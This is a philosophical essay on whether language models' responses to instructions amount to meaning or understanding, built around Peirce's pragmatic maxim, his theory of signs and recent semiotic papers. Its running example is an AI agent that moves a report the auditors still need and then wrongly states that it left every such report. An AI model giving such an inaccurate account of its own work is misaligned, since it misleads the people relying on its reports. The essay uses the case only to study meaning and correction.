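# Whether Language Models' Responses to Instructions Amount to Meaning or Understanding Without Inner Mental States

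## Instructions, responses and what "meaning" is taken to be

A large language model is a computer program that produces text piece by piece, based on the text so far. People mostly use these models by giving them instructions in ordinary language, such as to summarise a letter, find a mistake in code or move files. The response usually fits the instruction. Philosophers, linguists and computer scientists disagree about whether this amounts to meaning or understanding. Some hold that a system grasps what words mean if it acts on them appropriately and changes its behaviour when the results go wrong. Others hold that meaning or understanding also requires something inside the system, such as an intention or an experience.

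*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2022 survey of researchers in natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with human language, in which about half agreed that a model trained on text alone could understand language in some non-trivial sense. Developers now also train models on images, human judgements and the results of the models' own actions, so the survey question no longer describes the systems people use. The survey also left "understand" undefined, which may explain much of the disagreement.

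### How a model comes to respond to instructions

A language model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple calculating units joined by connections, with a number attached to each connection. These numbers are the model's weights, and there can be a great many of them. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) lists 2.8 trillion parameters for Kimi K3, a July 2026 model.

The network reads tokens, which are words or parts of words, and computes for every token in its vocabulary the probability that it comes next. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, write this as P(tokenᵢ | token₁, …, tokenᵢ₋₁). A shorter form is p(next token | context), where the context is the text the model can read at that moment. Given "To be or not to", a trained model might put the highest probability on "be". Software picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it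 to the context and runs the network again. The probability of a whole response t₁, t₂, …, tₙ is therefore a product:

p(response | instruction) = p(t₁ | instruction) × p(t₂ | instruction, t₁) × … × p(tₙ | instruction, t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

Training starts with ordinary text rather than instructions in particular. For each position in a passage, the training software compares the network's probabilities with the token that came next, then adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more probable. The usual measure of error is −log p(actual next token). With natural logarithms, this is about 0.7 when the model gave the right token an even chance and about 4.6 when it gave it one chance in a hundred. Developers repeat this over an enormous quantity of text, which Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) puts at more than 10 trillion tokens for its model Claude Opus 5.

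This stage, pretraining, yields a base model, which according to Millière and Buckner continues text plausibly but cannot reliably follow instructions. A base model given the line "Translate this letter into French" may well add a second request, since requests on web pages often come in lists. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, set out to address this mismatch between predicting the next token on a web page and doing what a user asks. Later methods have superseded theirs but still resemble it. A team of 40 contractors wrote exemplary responses, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them on about 13,000 instructions. The contractors also ranked alternative responses to about 33,000 instructions, and the researchers used these rankings to train a second network, the reward model, to predict which response a contractor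 would prefer. GPT-3 then produced responses to some 31,000 instructions, the reward model scored them, and training adjusted GPT-3's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely.

Imitating the exemplary responses is similar to pretraining. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) explains that it uses the same next-token loss, on pairs of prompt and response. Rewards are a bigger change, because they apply to the response as a whole. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) lists the kinds now in use: human feedback, answers that a program can check (mostly in mathematics and coding), and rubrics, which are explicit criteria that another language model uses to judge responses. OpenAI describes using rewards to train GPT-5.5 to write out a long chain of thought before it answers, which the 2022 work did not do.

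In the 2022 results, contractors preferred the largest retrained model's responses to GPT-3's in 85% of comparisons, give or take 3 points. They also preferred the responses of a retrained model with less than a hundredth of GPT-3's parameters. The retrained models followed instructions of kinds very rare in the new training data, such as requests to summarise code and, sometimes, requests in languages other than English. They still failed at some simple instructions and could miss a false premise in a question. These results measure how well the raters thought the responses fit the instructions, not whether the models meant anything by them.

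What such a model learned from text is hard to separate from what it learned from being instructed. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), which documents every stage of its model's training, reports that building the 32-billion-parameter base model took about 47 days and everything after it took about 9. But the base training also included instruction data, which the team deliberately added in a late stage.

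The weights normally stay fixed while a model is in use. The user's words go into the context, and the model responds to them. Developers can also connect a model to tools, which are other programs that carry out commands the model writes. *Fewer Tokens, Better Action* (2026), a study of robots controlled by language models, describes the model and the tool taking turns: the model reasons and issues a command, the tool returns text or images, and the model continues from there. An action taken through a tool counts as part of the response, just as a sentence does.

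The objective used to train a model doesn't fully describe what the model does. People commit what Millière and Buckner call the redescription fallacy when they conclude that, because pretraining minimises errors in predicting tokens, a model only predicts tokens and so cannot do anything as sophisticated as reasoning. They also overlook the training that follows pretraining. Rejecting the fallacy leaves open whether models mean or understand anything.

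### The archived reports

Suppose a company lets a model list folders, open documents and move them. An employee writes, "Archive last year's reports, but leave any the auditors still need." The model lists the folder, finds twelve reports from last year, opens a letter from the auditors, moves nine reports to the archive and leaves three where they are. It then writes, "I have left every report the auditors still need." This is false, because the auditors still need the inventory report, which was one of the nine. The employee tells the model this.

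The instruction doesn't name any files. Which reports it covers depends on facts about the auditors that it doesn't state, and "leave" must be read as "leave in place" rather than "abandon" or "bequeath". The response consists of some file movements and a sentence. The employee's correction changes the context but not the weights, so any difference in the model's next action comes through the context.

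### Three questions

Arguments about language models often start with one question and end with another, shifting between whether the model's sentence had a meaning, whether the model meant anything by it, and whether the model understood the instruction. In *Do LLMs Speak?*, Leighton (2025) similarly argues that the whole debate conflates distinct dimensions of meaning and agency.

Sentence meaning is what a sentence means in a public language, whoever produces it. Speaker meaning is what someone means by producing it on a particular occasion. The two can differ even in ordinary conversation. The philosopher Green, in *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, gives the example of a neighbour who says "That deerhound is beautiful" about a dog in the yard that is actually a wolfhound. She is referring to that dog, although her words refer to a different breed. Speaker meaning can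 also be missing. Green imagines uttering the Swahili sentence "Mbwa anabweka" without knowing that it means that the dog barks. If a dog is barking, he has said something true without knowing what he said.

Understanding can also occur without either. A clerk who reads the employee's instruction and silently moves the right files has understood it without producing a sentence that could mean anything. So the answers to the three questions vary independently, at least for human beings, and each needs its own argument for the archiving model. The model's sentence "I have left every report the auditors still need" looks false, and it can only be false if it means something. But the sentence's having a meaning doesn't settle whether the model was telling the employee anything, or whether it had understood what she wanted.

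*A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora* (2026) draws some of the same distinctions in symbols. M is the meaning a speaker intends, U is the utterance, and M̂ is the meaning the listener infers from U and the shared context. In the archive case, M is what the employee wanted, U is her sentence, and M̂ is whatever the model gets out of it, if anything. When the model reports back, it becomes the speaker, and M is then in doubt. The scheme has no symbol for sentence meaning, since U is only the linguistic form. This matters little in a model of people talking to each other, because speakers can be assumed to mean something, but when the speaker is a machine, sentence meaning may be the only meaning there is.

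Green calls it a "tempting muddle" to move from the premise that a model has no communicative intent to the conclusion that its text has no linguistic meaning. The inference is invalid as it stands, because people can also produce meaningful words that they don't mean. It would be valid with a further premise linking intent to linguistic meaning. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (Hattiangadi and Schoubye, 2025) supplies one, arguing that literal meaning itself requires certain intentions. Keeping the questions of intent and linguistic meaning apart doesn't refute that argument, but it does show that the argument must establish the link between them.

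On sentence meaning, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Meaning* (2010) distinguishes semantic theories, which assign contents to expressions, from metasemantic theories, which state the facts that give expressions those contents. Participants in this debate agree on what "archive" means in English but disagree about what makes it mean that, and whether the same facts hold when a model produces the word. Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, sorts positions by four yes-or-no choices, including whether semantics is a matter of inference between sentences or of reference to things. He finds defenders for only five of the sixteen possible combinations and argues for a sixth.

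### Four things called inner mental states

People who say that meaning requires inner mental states use that term in at least four different ways. In each, "inner" means more than "inside the machine", since nobody in the dispute denies that a model has billions of numbers inside it that change as it reads.

Private ideas are the oldest candidate for what meaning is. John Locke held in the seventeenth century that words stand for ideas in the mind of the person using them. On a view like his, the employee's word "auditors" gets its meaning from an idea in her mind that only she can inspect.

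A communicative intention is a speaker's intention to get something across to an audience by having the audience recognise that very intention. The idea comes from Paul Grice, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meaning and Communication* begins its discussion of intention-based theories of meaning with him. The employee wants the reports archived, and she writes her sentence so that the reader will recognise that she wants this. No image or inner speech has to accompany the intention. As Green remarks, the intentions that govern ordinary walking, eating and speaking are probably mostly implicit, so an account of meaning can require communicative intentions without relying on Locke's ideas.

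Internal representations with content are states in a system that are about something. Millière and Buckner give two conditions on which naturalistic theories have largely converged. The state must carry information about some feature, and the system must use that information to guide what it does. It must also be possible for the state to be wrong. In the archive case, such a representation might be a pattern of activity that differs between reports the auditors need and reports they don't, and steers the choice of files. For the inventory report, the pattern would have taken the wrong value. The standard example is a state in a frog's nervous system that represents flies. Philosophers who debate its content do not suppose that the frog intends to communicate, and they don't have to decide whether it is conscious.

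Conscious experience is the felt side of mental life, such as what it is like to see red or to follow a sentence. Millière and Buckner report an emerging consensus among philosophers and cognitive scientists that current language models are unlikely to be conscious, but they also report a survey of American adults in which 67% attributed some degree of consciousness to ChatGPT. How much the experts' view matters here depends on the account of understanding. It comes close to settling the case against the archiving model for someone who thinks understanding requires experience, but someone who requires only representations with content can accept it and still think the model understood the instruction.

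The chain of thought that some models write before answering consists of tokens, which the model produces in the same way as the rest of its response. OpenAI calls it internal, and it is easily mistaken for an idea, an intention, a representation or an experience. Whether any of these is behind the words is as much a question for this text as for any other the model writes. Millière and Buckner cite evidence that the content and validity of such text can correlate surprisingly little with whether the final answer is right.

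### Two kinds of account

According to a dispositional account that began with the American philosopher Charles Peirce, understanding a meaning is being ready to act in certain ways and to change how one acts in response to what happens. Whether the archiving model understood its instruction then depends on what it would do with other reports and other auditors, and on how its behavior would change after the employee's correction.

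On a mentalist account, meaning or understanding requires an inner mental state beyond any such readiness, and versions of the account differ over which of the four states is required. So two systems could in principle move the same files in every circumstance and respond the same way to every correction, while only one of them understood what the employee had asked.

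## Meaning as a habit of action

The dispositional account of meaning descends from Peirce's *How to Make Our Ideas Clear*, published in the *Popular Science Monthly* in January 1878. Peirce complained that logicians accepted only two grades of clarity. They called an idea clear to someone who could recognise it without hesitation, and distinct to someone who could also define it. Peirce thought a person could do both and still lack a full grasp of the idea, because familiarity may be no more than a feeling of mastery and a definition only puts existing beliefs in order.

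Peirce's alternative starts from the purpose of thinking, which is to settle doubt about how to act. The doubt may be as slight as a passenger's hesitation over whether to pay her fare with a nickel or five coppers. Once she has decided, she stops thinking and has a belief. According to Peirce, a belief is something we are aware of, it ends the doubt, and it establishes a habit, or rule of action. Beliefs that establish the same rule are the same belief, even if they feel different to the people who hold them, just as a tune stays the same in another key. He concludes that "what a thing means is simply what habits it involves". To identify a habit, we have to ask how it might lead someone to act in any possible circumstances, including very improbable ones.

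Philosophers now usually call Peirce's rule for making concepts clear the pragmatic maxim. We clarify a concept by considering which effects we take its object to have, counting only those that "might conceivably have practical bearings". For Peirce, our conception of those effects is our whole conception of the object. His simplest example is hardness. To call a thing hard is to say that many other substances will not scratch it, and there is no further quality of hardness to grasp.

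Peirce then imagined a diamond that forms inside a cushion of soft cotton and burns up before anything tests its hardness. He said we could call this diamond soft without saying anything false, because the question concerns only how we arrange our words. His answer is awkward for anyone who defines meaning by what an interpreter would do, since most of those possible responses are never tested. It also fits badly with his own remark that a habit's identity depends partly on how it would lead us to act in improbable circumstances.

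### From sensible effects to conduct

Peirce kept rewording the maxim for 35 years. *Peirce's Maxim of Pragmatism* (Schmidt, 2020) collects 61 formulations: the original, 13 variants that keep its form, and 47 freer restatements, the last from 1913. By 1905 Peirce was writing that possibility is "sometimes of a real kind", and in 1907 he added that no collection of actual events could complete the meaning of a "would-be". On this later view, the diamond in the cotton was hard because a knife would not have scratched it.

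He also came to look for the relevant effects in the person who has the concept. In 1878 they seem to be effects of the object, such as a stone's resistance to a knife. In a 1903 version, he treated every theoretical statement as a confused way of expressing a conditional that ends in an imperative. In 1905 he identified the purport of a symbol with all the kinds of rational conduct that would follow from accepting it, whatever the person's circumstances and desires. In 1907 he explained that the meaning of a general concept cannot be any collection of expected experiences, because each experience is a single event, whereas a habit is itself general.

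Schmidt concludes that for Peirce the meaning of a concept is a conditional about the deliberate, self-controlled conduct of its interpreters. His reading and the more common one give the conditional different forms:

- Common reading: if someone did A in conditions C, result R would follow.
- Schmidt's reading: if you intend result R in conditions C, do A.

On the common reading, calling a stone hard means "if someone drew a knife across this stone, no scratch would appear". On Schmidt's reading, it means something like "if you want a surface that a knife won't mark, use this stone". The statement about the stone is true if and only if the rule for conduct will never conflict with experience, so Schmidt calls the common reading incomplete but not incorrect.

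Not all of Peirce's texts support Schmidt's view. In 1907, the year of the versions that give habits the largest role, Peirce also wrote that the "kernel of pragmatism" concerns how the thing described would behave in given circumstances. Zhu (2024), in *Peirce's philosophy of language*, argues that habits of conduct are part of the method for determining a meaning, while the meaning itself consists of the effects. If so, Peirce had a method for finding out what words mean, but not a theory that meaning consists in habits. But just before this, Zhu quotes a passage in which Peirce places the "adequate ultimate interpretation" of a concept in a habit of conduct, which is closer to Schmidt's view.

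Peirce restricted the maxim to what he called intellectual concepts, the ones that arguments about matters of fact can depend on. Schmidt gives hard and soft as examples, in contrast to red and blue. Zhu adds that Peirce could find no pragmatic meaning for proper names, which only pick out individuals. In the instruction about the auditors, the account therefore covers "archive", "report" and "need", but it would not cover the firm's name or what it is like to see the colour of a folder. The objection that a system has never felt anything therefore does not undermine the account of "archive", unless having a habit itself involves feeling.

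### Signs and interpretants

By 1907 Peirce was using his theory of signs to defend the maxim. Hookway (2011), in *The Pragmatic Maxim and the Proof of Pragmatism (3)*, introduces the theory with the example of someone who takes a rash as a sign of measles. The rash is the sign, measles is its object, and the interpretant is the person's reaction, in which she takes the rash to stand for measles. She might judge that the patient has measles, expect other symptoms, or keep her distance. An interpretant therefore need not be a thought, but it must be a response to the measles by way of the rash. Someone who backs away because rashes disgust him is responding only to the rash.

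Peirce classified signs as icons, indices or symbols according to how they relate to their objects. A rash is an index of measles because measles causes it, while a word is a symbol because it stands for its object by convention. Despite these differences, he held that words and thoughts have interpretants just as rashes do.

Peirce also distinguished several interpretants of a single sign. In one of his examples, which Zhu reports, an infantry captain gives the order "Ground arms!" The dynamic interpretant is the order's actual effect, such as the thump of the muskets on the ground. The immediate interpretant is the interpretation the order is fit to receive before anyone responds to it, and Peirce says people ordinarily call this the meaning of a sign. The final interpretant is the effect the order would have on any mind that considered it sufficiently. Peirce put this as a conditional,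 saying that if such and such happened to any mind, the sign would determine that mind to such and such conduct.

Hookway explains the distinction in terms of what an interpreter can learn. The immediate interpretant covers what she can learn from the meaning of the words alone, and the final interpretant covers everything a competent interpreter could eventually learn, given her goals and growing knowledge. The dynamic interpretant, which is what she actually makes of the words, normally falls in between. He adds that it can presumably contain error, while the other two cannot. If a soldier hears "Ground arms!" and shoulders his musket, his movement is wrong only because the order called for a different response.

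The 1907 manuscript also divides interpretants into emotional, energetic and logical ones, which are roughly a feeling, an effort and something like a thought. Scholars disagree over whether this is the same division under new names. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Peirce's Theory of Signs* gives some reasons to think it is, including Peirce's constant experiments with terminology. Either way, his argument for habits concerns the logical interpretant.

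### The argument of 1907

If every interpretant is itself a sign, each one needs another interpretant, and the series never ends. This is like looking up every word in a definition, then every word in those definitions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that Peirce knowingly accepted this endless series in the 1860s. He later argued that the interpretation of a concept can end with what he called its ultimate logical interpretant.

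He was dissatisfied with two arguments before he reached the one he kept. He had reasoned that an interpretant comes after its sign and must therefore concern the future, but Hookway objects that this confuses when an interpretation happens with what it is about. Peirce then examined about twenty concepts, a few of them mathematical. In each case, applying the concept amounted to declaring that a certain operation would have a certain general result. But twenty examples could not explain why this must hold for every concept. His remaining argument has these steps:

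1. Intellectual concepts are general, or closely connected with what is general, so whatever ultimately interprets one must be general too.
2. An interpretant is a mental effect, and the mental facts that have general reference are conceptions, desires, expectations and habits.
3. A conception cannot be the ultimate interpretant, because it is a sign of the intellectual kind and needs a logical interpretant itself.
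4. Desires and expectations cannot be the ultimate interpretant, because they are general only through their connection with concepts. Wanting an apple, as opposed to this apple, already takes the concept of an apple.
5. A habit is general and is not a sign.
6. The ultimate logical interpretant of a concept is therefore a habit, or a change of habit.

Peirce admitted that his premise about generality was "only a strong impression" from a lifetime of studying signs. His step about conceptions is also open to question. Hookway points out that explaining a bachelor as an unmarried adult man is informative, and that someone might propose to interpret every concept through its connections with others. Peirce's reasoning rules out this proposal only if he is asking how there can be concepts at all, and if the answer must come from something other than concepts.

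Hookway gives some support for judging understanding by use rather than by definitions. A person can repeat the definition of "complex number" without understanding it, even if she believes she does. But if she can use the concept successfully, he says, there is no further question of whether she understands it. Mentalists deny this last claim, so it cannot be a neutral premise for deciding between their accounts and those based on habits of action.

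Peirce's argument has other gaps. He gives no reason to think his list of four is complete. He argues that logical interpretants have a conditional form, but Hookway finds nothing in the argument that connects the conditional with practical bearings or sensory experience, as the maxim requires. Peirce also doesn't rule out habits of inference that have no connection with action. Someone might correctly infer "this report must stay" from "the auditors need this report", and then infer further sentences, without any tendency to do anything with a report. The 1907 argument allows the interpretation of "need" to end in such habits. John Fitzgerald, an earlier commentator, suggested that Peirce was relying on the purpose of sign users, who are ultimately engaged in inquiry, but Hookway finds little support for this in the manuscripts.

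A mentalist's best objection is that Peirce doesn't argue for his list of four candidates, so an inner state of some other kind might be a fifth. Peirce could reply that an internal representation with content looks like a mental sign, which would need an interpretant, that a communicative intention, like a desire, is general only through the concepts in it, and that an episode of conscious experience is a single event. However, someone who thinks that a representation gets its content from how the system uses it, as with the frog's state that represents flies, will say that it needs no further interpreting. All these replies also assume that interpretation must be able to end in something that is not a sign, which, as Hookway observes, Peirce does little to establish.

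### Habits and mere dispositions

Peirce's account would fail if every disposition counted as a habit, since a wine glass is disposed to break when dropped and nobody thinks it understands anything. In a passage from the 1907 manuscript that Hookway quotes, Peirce says that habits differ from other dispositions in their origin, because they form when someone repeatedly behaves the same way in similar circumstances. He adds that people control themselves by controlling their habits. A habit is still a disposition in the broad sense, because it is a fact about what someone would do in given circumstances, but the person acquired it through past behaviour and can revise it.

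Peirce thought that someone who has no chance to practise an action can still form a habit by repeatedly imagining it. These "fancied reiterations" work best, he says, when each comes with an effort like that of issuing a command to one's future self. A clerk could prepare for an upcoming audit in this way.

People also use "habit" for addictions, which is almost the opposite of what Peirce meant. Hookway notes that an addict's habit interferes with her deliberation and self-control. A habit in Peirce's sense usually operates without deliberation, but the person who has it can evaluate it and presumably stop herself from acting on it. In an 1895 manuscript, Peirce considers a man who believes that alcohol is harmful, wants not to injure himself, and drinks anyway for the momentary satisfaction. Peirce says the man is not acting deliberately, so his drinking is compatible with the belief.

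Hookway mentions that some readers accuse Peirce of reductive behaviourism, the view that beliefs and meanings are nothing more than patterns of outward behaviour, but the example of the drinker shows why this charge is too simple. That evening he may behave like someone who thinks alcohol harmless. The two men would still act differently if they deliberated, and for Peirce deliberation includes inner rehearsal and judgement of one's own conduct. Peirce also means more by conduct than bodily movement. In the versions that Schmidt collects, Peirce denies that the contraction of muscles can be the final issue of an idea, and says that we must describe an action by its aim.

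### How much of a mind a habit requires

In the 1907 argument, Peirce calls a change of habit a "mental effect". If he means an effect in consciousness, his theory requires an inner state beyond any readiness to act, and so is partly mentalist.

Several passages support that reading. In 1878 he listed awareness among the properties of belief. In a 1901 version in Schmidt's collection, he wrote that the meaning of a proposition is the "conscious habit" that someone who believes it will have. And in a passage from the 1907 manuscript, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he said that the interpretant always includes feelings, since there must at least be a sense of comprehending the meaning.

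However, Hookway reports that Peirce assumed only provisionally that interpretants are modifications of consciousness, and soon recognised this as an oversimplification. In 1878 Peirce also denied that differences in the "manner of consciousness" of beliefs could make them different beliefs. In the last of the 61 formulations, from 1913, he says it is safer to define mental characters "as far as possible" by their outward manifestations, because we can't directly observe what passes in another person's consciousness and may not observe our own accurately.

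The passages are compatible if awareness accompanies a belief without helping to determine which belief it is. Two people with the same habits would then mean the same thing, even if their experiences differed. But something with no awareness at all might still be unable to have those habits. The 1913 advice doesn't settle whether it could, because the advice is about method. Defining the mental by what we can observe may be safer even if the mental includes more than that.

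Peirce's account does require self-control. An interpreter must be able to compare its tendencies with some aim, try out alternatives and change those tendencies. Peirce's definition of a habit doesn't specify how such control works, so it doesn't settle whether anything could exercise it without consciousness.

### Five conditions on an interpreter

Taken together, Peirce's texts yield five conditions that an interpreter must meet in order to grasp an intellectual concept:

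1. The interpreter has a general tendency, which covers an open range of cases, including some that never arise.
2. The interpreter acquired the tendency through repetition, in action or in imagination.
3. Interpretation ends in the tendency itself and not in another sign, such as a paraphrase.
4. The tendency answers to experience, so that it changes when results go against it.
5. The tendency is under the interpreter's own control.

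Generality and the requirement that interpretation end in something other than a sign come from the 1907 argument and are only as secure as it is. Repetition and control come from Peirce's definition of a habit. The requirement about experience has to come from the maxim. In 1903 Peirce wrote that the elements of every concept enter thought through perception and leave it through purposive action. Schmidt's pair of conditionals explains why perception and action are both necessary. Someone who acts on a rule of conduct that depends on a false expectation about its object can find that the rule conflicts with her experience, which gives her a reason to revise it.

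Suppose the employee gives the same instruction to a human clerk. The clerk reads the auditors' letter and makes the same mistake as the model, archiving nine reports, including the inventory report.

A clerk who was guessing might have moved the same nine reports, so moving them once doesn't show that this clerk's tendency is general. That depends on what he would have done if the auditors had asked for different reports, or if they had finished their work and needed none. His tendency can be general even though neither case arose and he made a mistake in the case that did.

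The clerk acquired the tendency over years of filing and of speaking English. A clerk on his first day may never have archived anything, but he has put things away and kept back what other people needed, and he can rehearse the new task in his head. The condition excludes someone who, by chance, wakes up with all the right tendencies but has never practiced. This is the hardest of the five conditions to justify, since such a person would carry out the instruction just as well. Peirce makes repetition part of what a habit is when he distinguishes habits from dispositions, but he gives no reason to think that understanding requires repetition.

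If the employee asks the clerk what he thought she wanted, he may say, "Put the old ones away, except the ones under audit." That answer is another sign, and he could have produced it by substituting one phrase for another. His interpretation ends in his readiness to archive one report and leave another where it is, and he doesn't need to say anything to himself first.

The employee now tells him that the auditors still need the inventory report. If he apologises but leaves it in the archive, he has responded only in words. If he brings it back but would make the same mistake tomorrow, he has carried out a new instruction without changing his habit. He has changed his habit if the mistake leads him to read the next letter to the end before he moves anything.

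To have control, he must do more than respond to the employee. He may notice for himself that he skims long letters, decide that this serves auditors poorly, and practise reading more slowly. He does this consciously and intentionally, so we can't learn from his case whether control requires consciousness or intentions. A colleague might improve just as much, but only because a manager checks every file and makes him repeat the task until he gets it right. The colleague's tendency changes in response to experience, but the manager controls it.

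## Prompts as signs and responses as interpretations

In Peirce's example of an infantry captain giving an order, the order's dynamic interpretant is what the soldiers do. Several recent writers compare a language model to the soldiers and its user to the captain. They all use Peirce's theory of signs but disagree about whether the model interprets anything.

### The instruction as a sign

*The meaning of prompts and the prompts of meaning* (Thellefsen, Dewi and Sørensen, 2025) matches each part of Peirce's sign relation to part of an exchange with a model. The sign is the text of the instruction. Its object is what the user intends and what the instruction is about. Its interpretant is the model's processing of the text and the resulting response.

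Following Peirce, they divide the object in two. The immediate object is the object as the sign presents it, here the part of the user's aim that she put into words. The dynamic object is that object as it exists apart from the sign. In the employee's instruction, the immediate object includes "any the auditors still need", while the dynamic object includes the inventory report, which the auditors need whether or not anyone says so.

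Thellefsen and colleagues say that the model interprets by statistical pattern matching, without conscious understanding, but still takes part in the process of meaning. *A Semiotics-Aware Framework for Evaluating Fidelity and Coverage in Natural Language Generation* (2026) instead ties all interpretation to "an agent who brings intentionality to the sign", where intentionality is the mind's capacity to be directed at something. Thellefsen and colleagues also deny that models have intentionality, so if interpretation requires it, the response is not an interpretant by their own description. But Peirce does not clearly support this requirement, since he assumed only provisionally that interpretants are modifications of consciousness.

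He did require an interpretant to respond to the object by way of the sign, which is why someone who backs away from a rash in disgust is not interpreting it as measles. A formula in Prickly Paradigm Press' *the monster in the machine*, a newsletter about the book *Last Words*, helps to show how a model might fail this test:

I = A_θ(S)

S is the instruction, I is the response, and A_θ is the model with weights θ. In this formula, the weights determine the response, rather than a human interpreter's values, and there is no term for the object. If the model reacted only to the employee's wording, it would be like the man who dislikes rashes. But S has to cover everything in the context, including the auditors' letter. If the letter had asked for other reports, and the model had then left those in place when given the same instruction, its response would depend on what the auditors need, as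 conveyed by the words. A short program that searched the letter for file names could also pass this test, so passing it makes the response an interpretant only in an undemanding sense.

### Three conditions for communication

Thellefsen and colleagues don't think an interpretant is enough for communication. They rely on an older model called the DynaCom, on which communication succeeds when the interpreter grasps what the speaker or writer meant. It sets three conditions:

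1. The two parties share a universe of discourse, meaning a common setting of language, subject and conventions.
2. Both have collateral experience, which is the background knowledge and the interpretive habits that they bring to the exchange.
3. They reach a shared interpretant, or "cominterpretant", an act of interpretation which confirms that the interpreter has grasped the intended meaning.

The archiving model plausibly meets the condition about discourse, since its training text includes a great deal of English about offices and files. The condition about collateral experience is harder to meet. Thellefsen and colleagues concede that the user draws on lived experience while the model uses statistical associations from its training data, but they think communication can succeed if the two correspond. However, Peirce meant acquaintance with the object from some source other than the sign,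 and associations between words come from more signs.

The third condition causes the most trouble, because Thellefsen and colleagues locate the shared interpretant in the user's evaluation of the response, such as whether she finds it relevant or insightful. The employee could read "I have left every report the auditors still need", find it clear and helpful, and go home even though the inventory report is in the archive. Similarly, someone who asks a question, opens a holy book at random and finds the passage apt has interpreted the passage without the book having interpreted his question.

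Thellefsen and colleagues could reply that the book fails the other two conditions. It does, but then those conditions distinguish the model from the book, and the user's evaluation is evidence only about the user. Peirce's own version of the shared interpretant, from 1906, required much more than one party's approval. It was an effect on a mind into which the minds of speaker and interpreter have to fuse.

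They also compare Peirce's final interpretant to a habitual understanding that grows through repeated successful exchanges. In their description, the user sees what went wrong, revises her picture of the model and writes a better instruction. She is acquiring a habit, while the only change for the model is in its context.

### Whether a response can end an interpretation

A model's written response is a sign for the user, whose reaction may lead to another instruction. Thellefsen and colleagues write this series as S₁ → I₁/S₂ → I₂/S₃ → …, where each interpretant I is also the next sign S. *On Semiotic-Grounded Interpretive Evaluation of Generative Art* (2026), which covers instructions and the images models make from them, calls this "cascaded semiosis". It represents each step as a triple (o, s, i) of object, sign and interpretant, where the i of one triple can be the s of the next.

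Peirce's 1907 argument concerned how such a series can end. A written reply can't end it, because the reply needs an interpretant of its own. A model that only wrote that it would put away the old reports except those under audit would be like the clerk who paraphrases his instruction. The series that Thellefsen and colleagues describe ends in the user, when she reaches a stable interpretation that closes the gap between what she knew and what she wanted to know.

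Moving a file seems more final, because once the model has moved a report, the report is in the archive whether or not anyone interprets this. The employee may later take a gap in the folder as a sign that the report is archived, but the model has carried out the instruction even if she doesn't. The model itself produces only a written command, which another program executes, so a sceptic might say that the model doesn't move the file. But a clerk's hand also moves because of signals in his nerves, and we still say that he moved the file.

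Even so, moving a file isn't Peirce's ultimate logical interpretant. It is a single event, like the thump of the muskets, and he thought the interpretation of a general concept must end in something general. The best candidate for that interpretant is a readiness to archive some reports and leave others, which the model would have exercised each time it moved one of the nine files. A written reply could come from the same readiness. So connecting a model to tools doesn't by itself give it a habit, and a model that only writes might still have a general tendency behind its words. Tools more clearly change what the model receives, because they add the results of its actions to its context.

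### Icons, indices and symbols

The philosopher Catherine Legg reaches a much less favourable verdict than Thellefsen and colleagues. Her chapter "Peirce and Generative AI" appears in Lane's *Pragmatism revisited* (2026), and her argument turns on Peirce's division of signs into three kinds:

- **Symbols**, such as the word "archive", stand for their objects by convention or habit.
- **Indices**, such as the rash that measles causes, have a real connection with their objects.
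- **Icons** stand for their objects through features of their own that they share with them. On a floor plan, the lines are arranged as the walls are.

A sign can be of more than one kind at once. A photograph of a shelf is an icon because it resembles the shelf and an index because light from the shelf produced it. Thellefsen and colleagues find all three kinds in instructions. A worked example that shows the model what sort of answer to give is an icon, "the text above" is an index, and most ordinary words are symbols.

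Legg argues that engineers have captured a form of symbol use but not the use of indices or icons. She thinks that models have no connection with particular things in the world, and are not accountable to them, because they lack indices, and that structural relations, especially logical ones, don't constrain models enough because they lack icons. She uses "symbol" in Peirce's sense, which, according to *A Metasemantic-Metapragmatic Framework for Taxonomizing Multimodal Communicative Alignment* (2025), only partly overlaps with the usual sense of symbolic representation in cognitive science.

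*Navigational Thinking as an Emerging Paradigm of Computer Science* (2026) defends almost the opposite view, that generative AI works by indices. It argues that a model represents words as points in a high-dimensional space and that meaning depends on directions in that space. But the paper also quotes Peirce, who defines an index as referring to its object "by virtue of being really affected by that Object". Training text determined the position of the word "inventory" in the model's space, so that position is at best an index of how people write about inventories. This particular inventory report probably had no effect on it. Leighton draws a related distinction between representation that consists in inferential relations and representation that tracks the environment.

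### Images and tool results as indices

Legg's claim about indices is most plausible for a model that has only its training text and a typed question. The archiving model also has a list of the folder's contents, which a tool produced by reading the disk. *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (2026) suggests a way to decide whether such a list is an index. It counts a message as an index of the sender's private state to the extent that the state causes the message to be what it is. It expresses this dependence in terms of mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another.

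The same measure can apply to a folder F and a list L:

I(F; L) = H(F) − H(F | L)

H(F) is our uncertainty about the folder, in bits, before reading the list, and H(F | L) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. If there are eight equally likely arrangements of the files and the list always reveals the actual one, the mutual information is 3 bits. If the tool returned the same list regardless, the mutual information would be zero. Mutual information alone doesn't show that the folder caused the list, because a list saved yesterday may match today's folder perfectly. To test for causation, someone would have to change the folder and see whether the list changes.

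The paper also requires that communication be necessary, so that the content of a message makes a difference to what happens. The archiving model would meet this requirement if the list affects which files it moves, as it does when the model takes file names from the list and uses them in its commands. Similarly, a model that answers a question by reading a photograph of a shelf is using an index of that shelf, whereas a computer-generated picture would not connect the model with any particular shelf.

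Legg responded to a version of this reply in a February 2025 exchange, which Gary Richmond forwarded with her permission to a mailing list about Peirce. A member called Ulysses argued that programs can connect models causally to the world, as when a model writes working code. Legg called this "somewhat true", but said genuine coupling is a continuous feedback loop. If the yellow chair in front of her turned into a yellow snake, she would react and try to update her beliefs. If a model writes code and someone tests it only later, she said, that is "not entirely dynamic".

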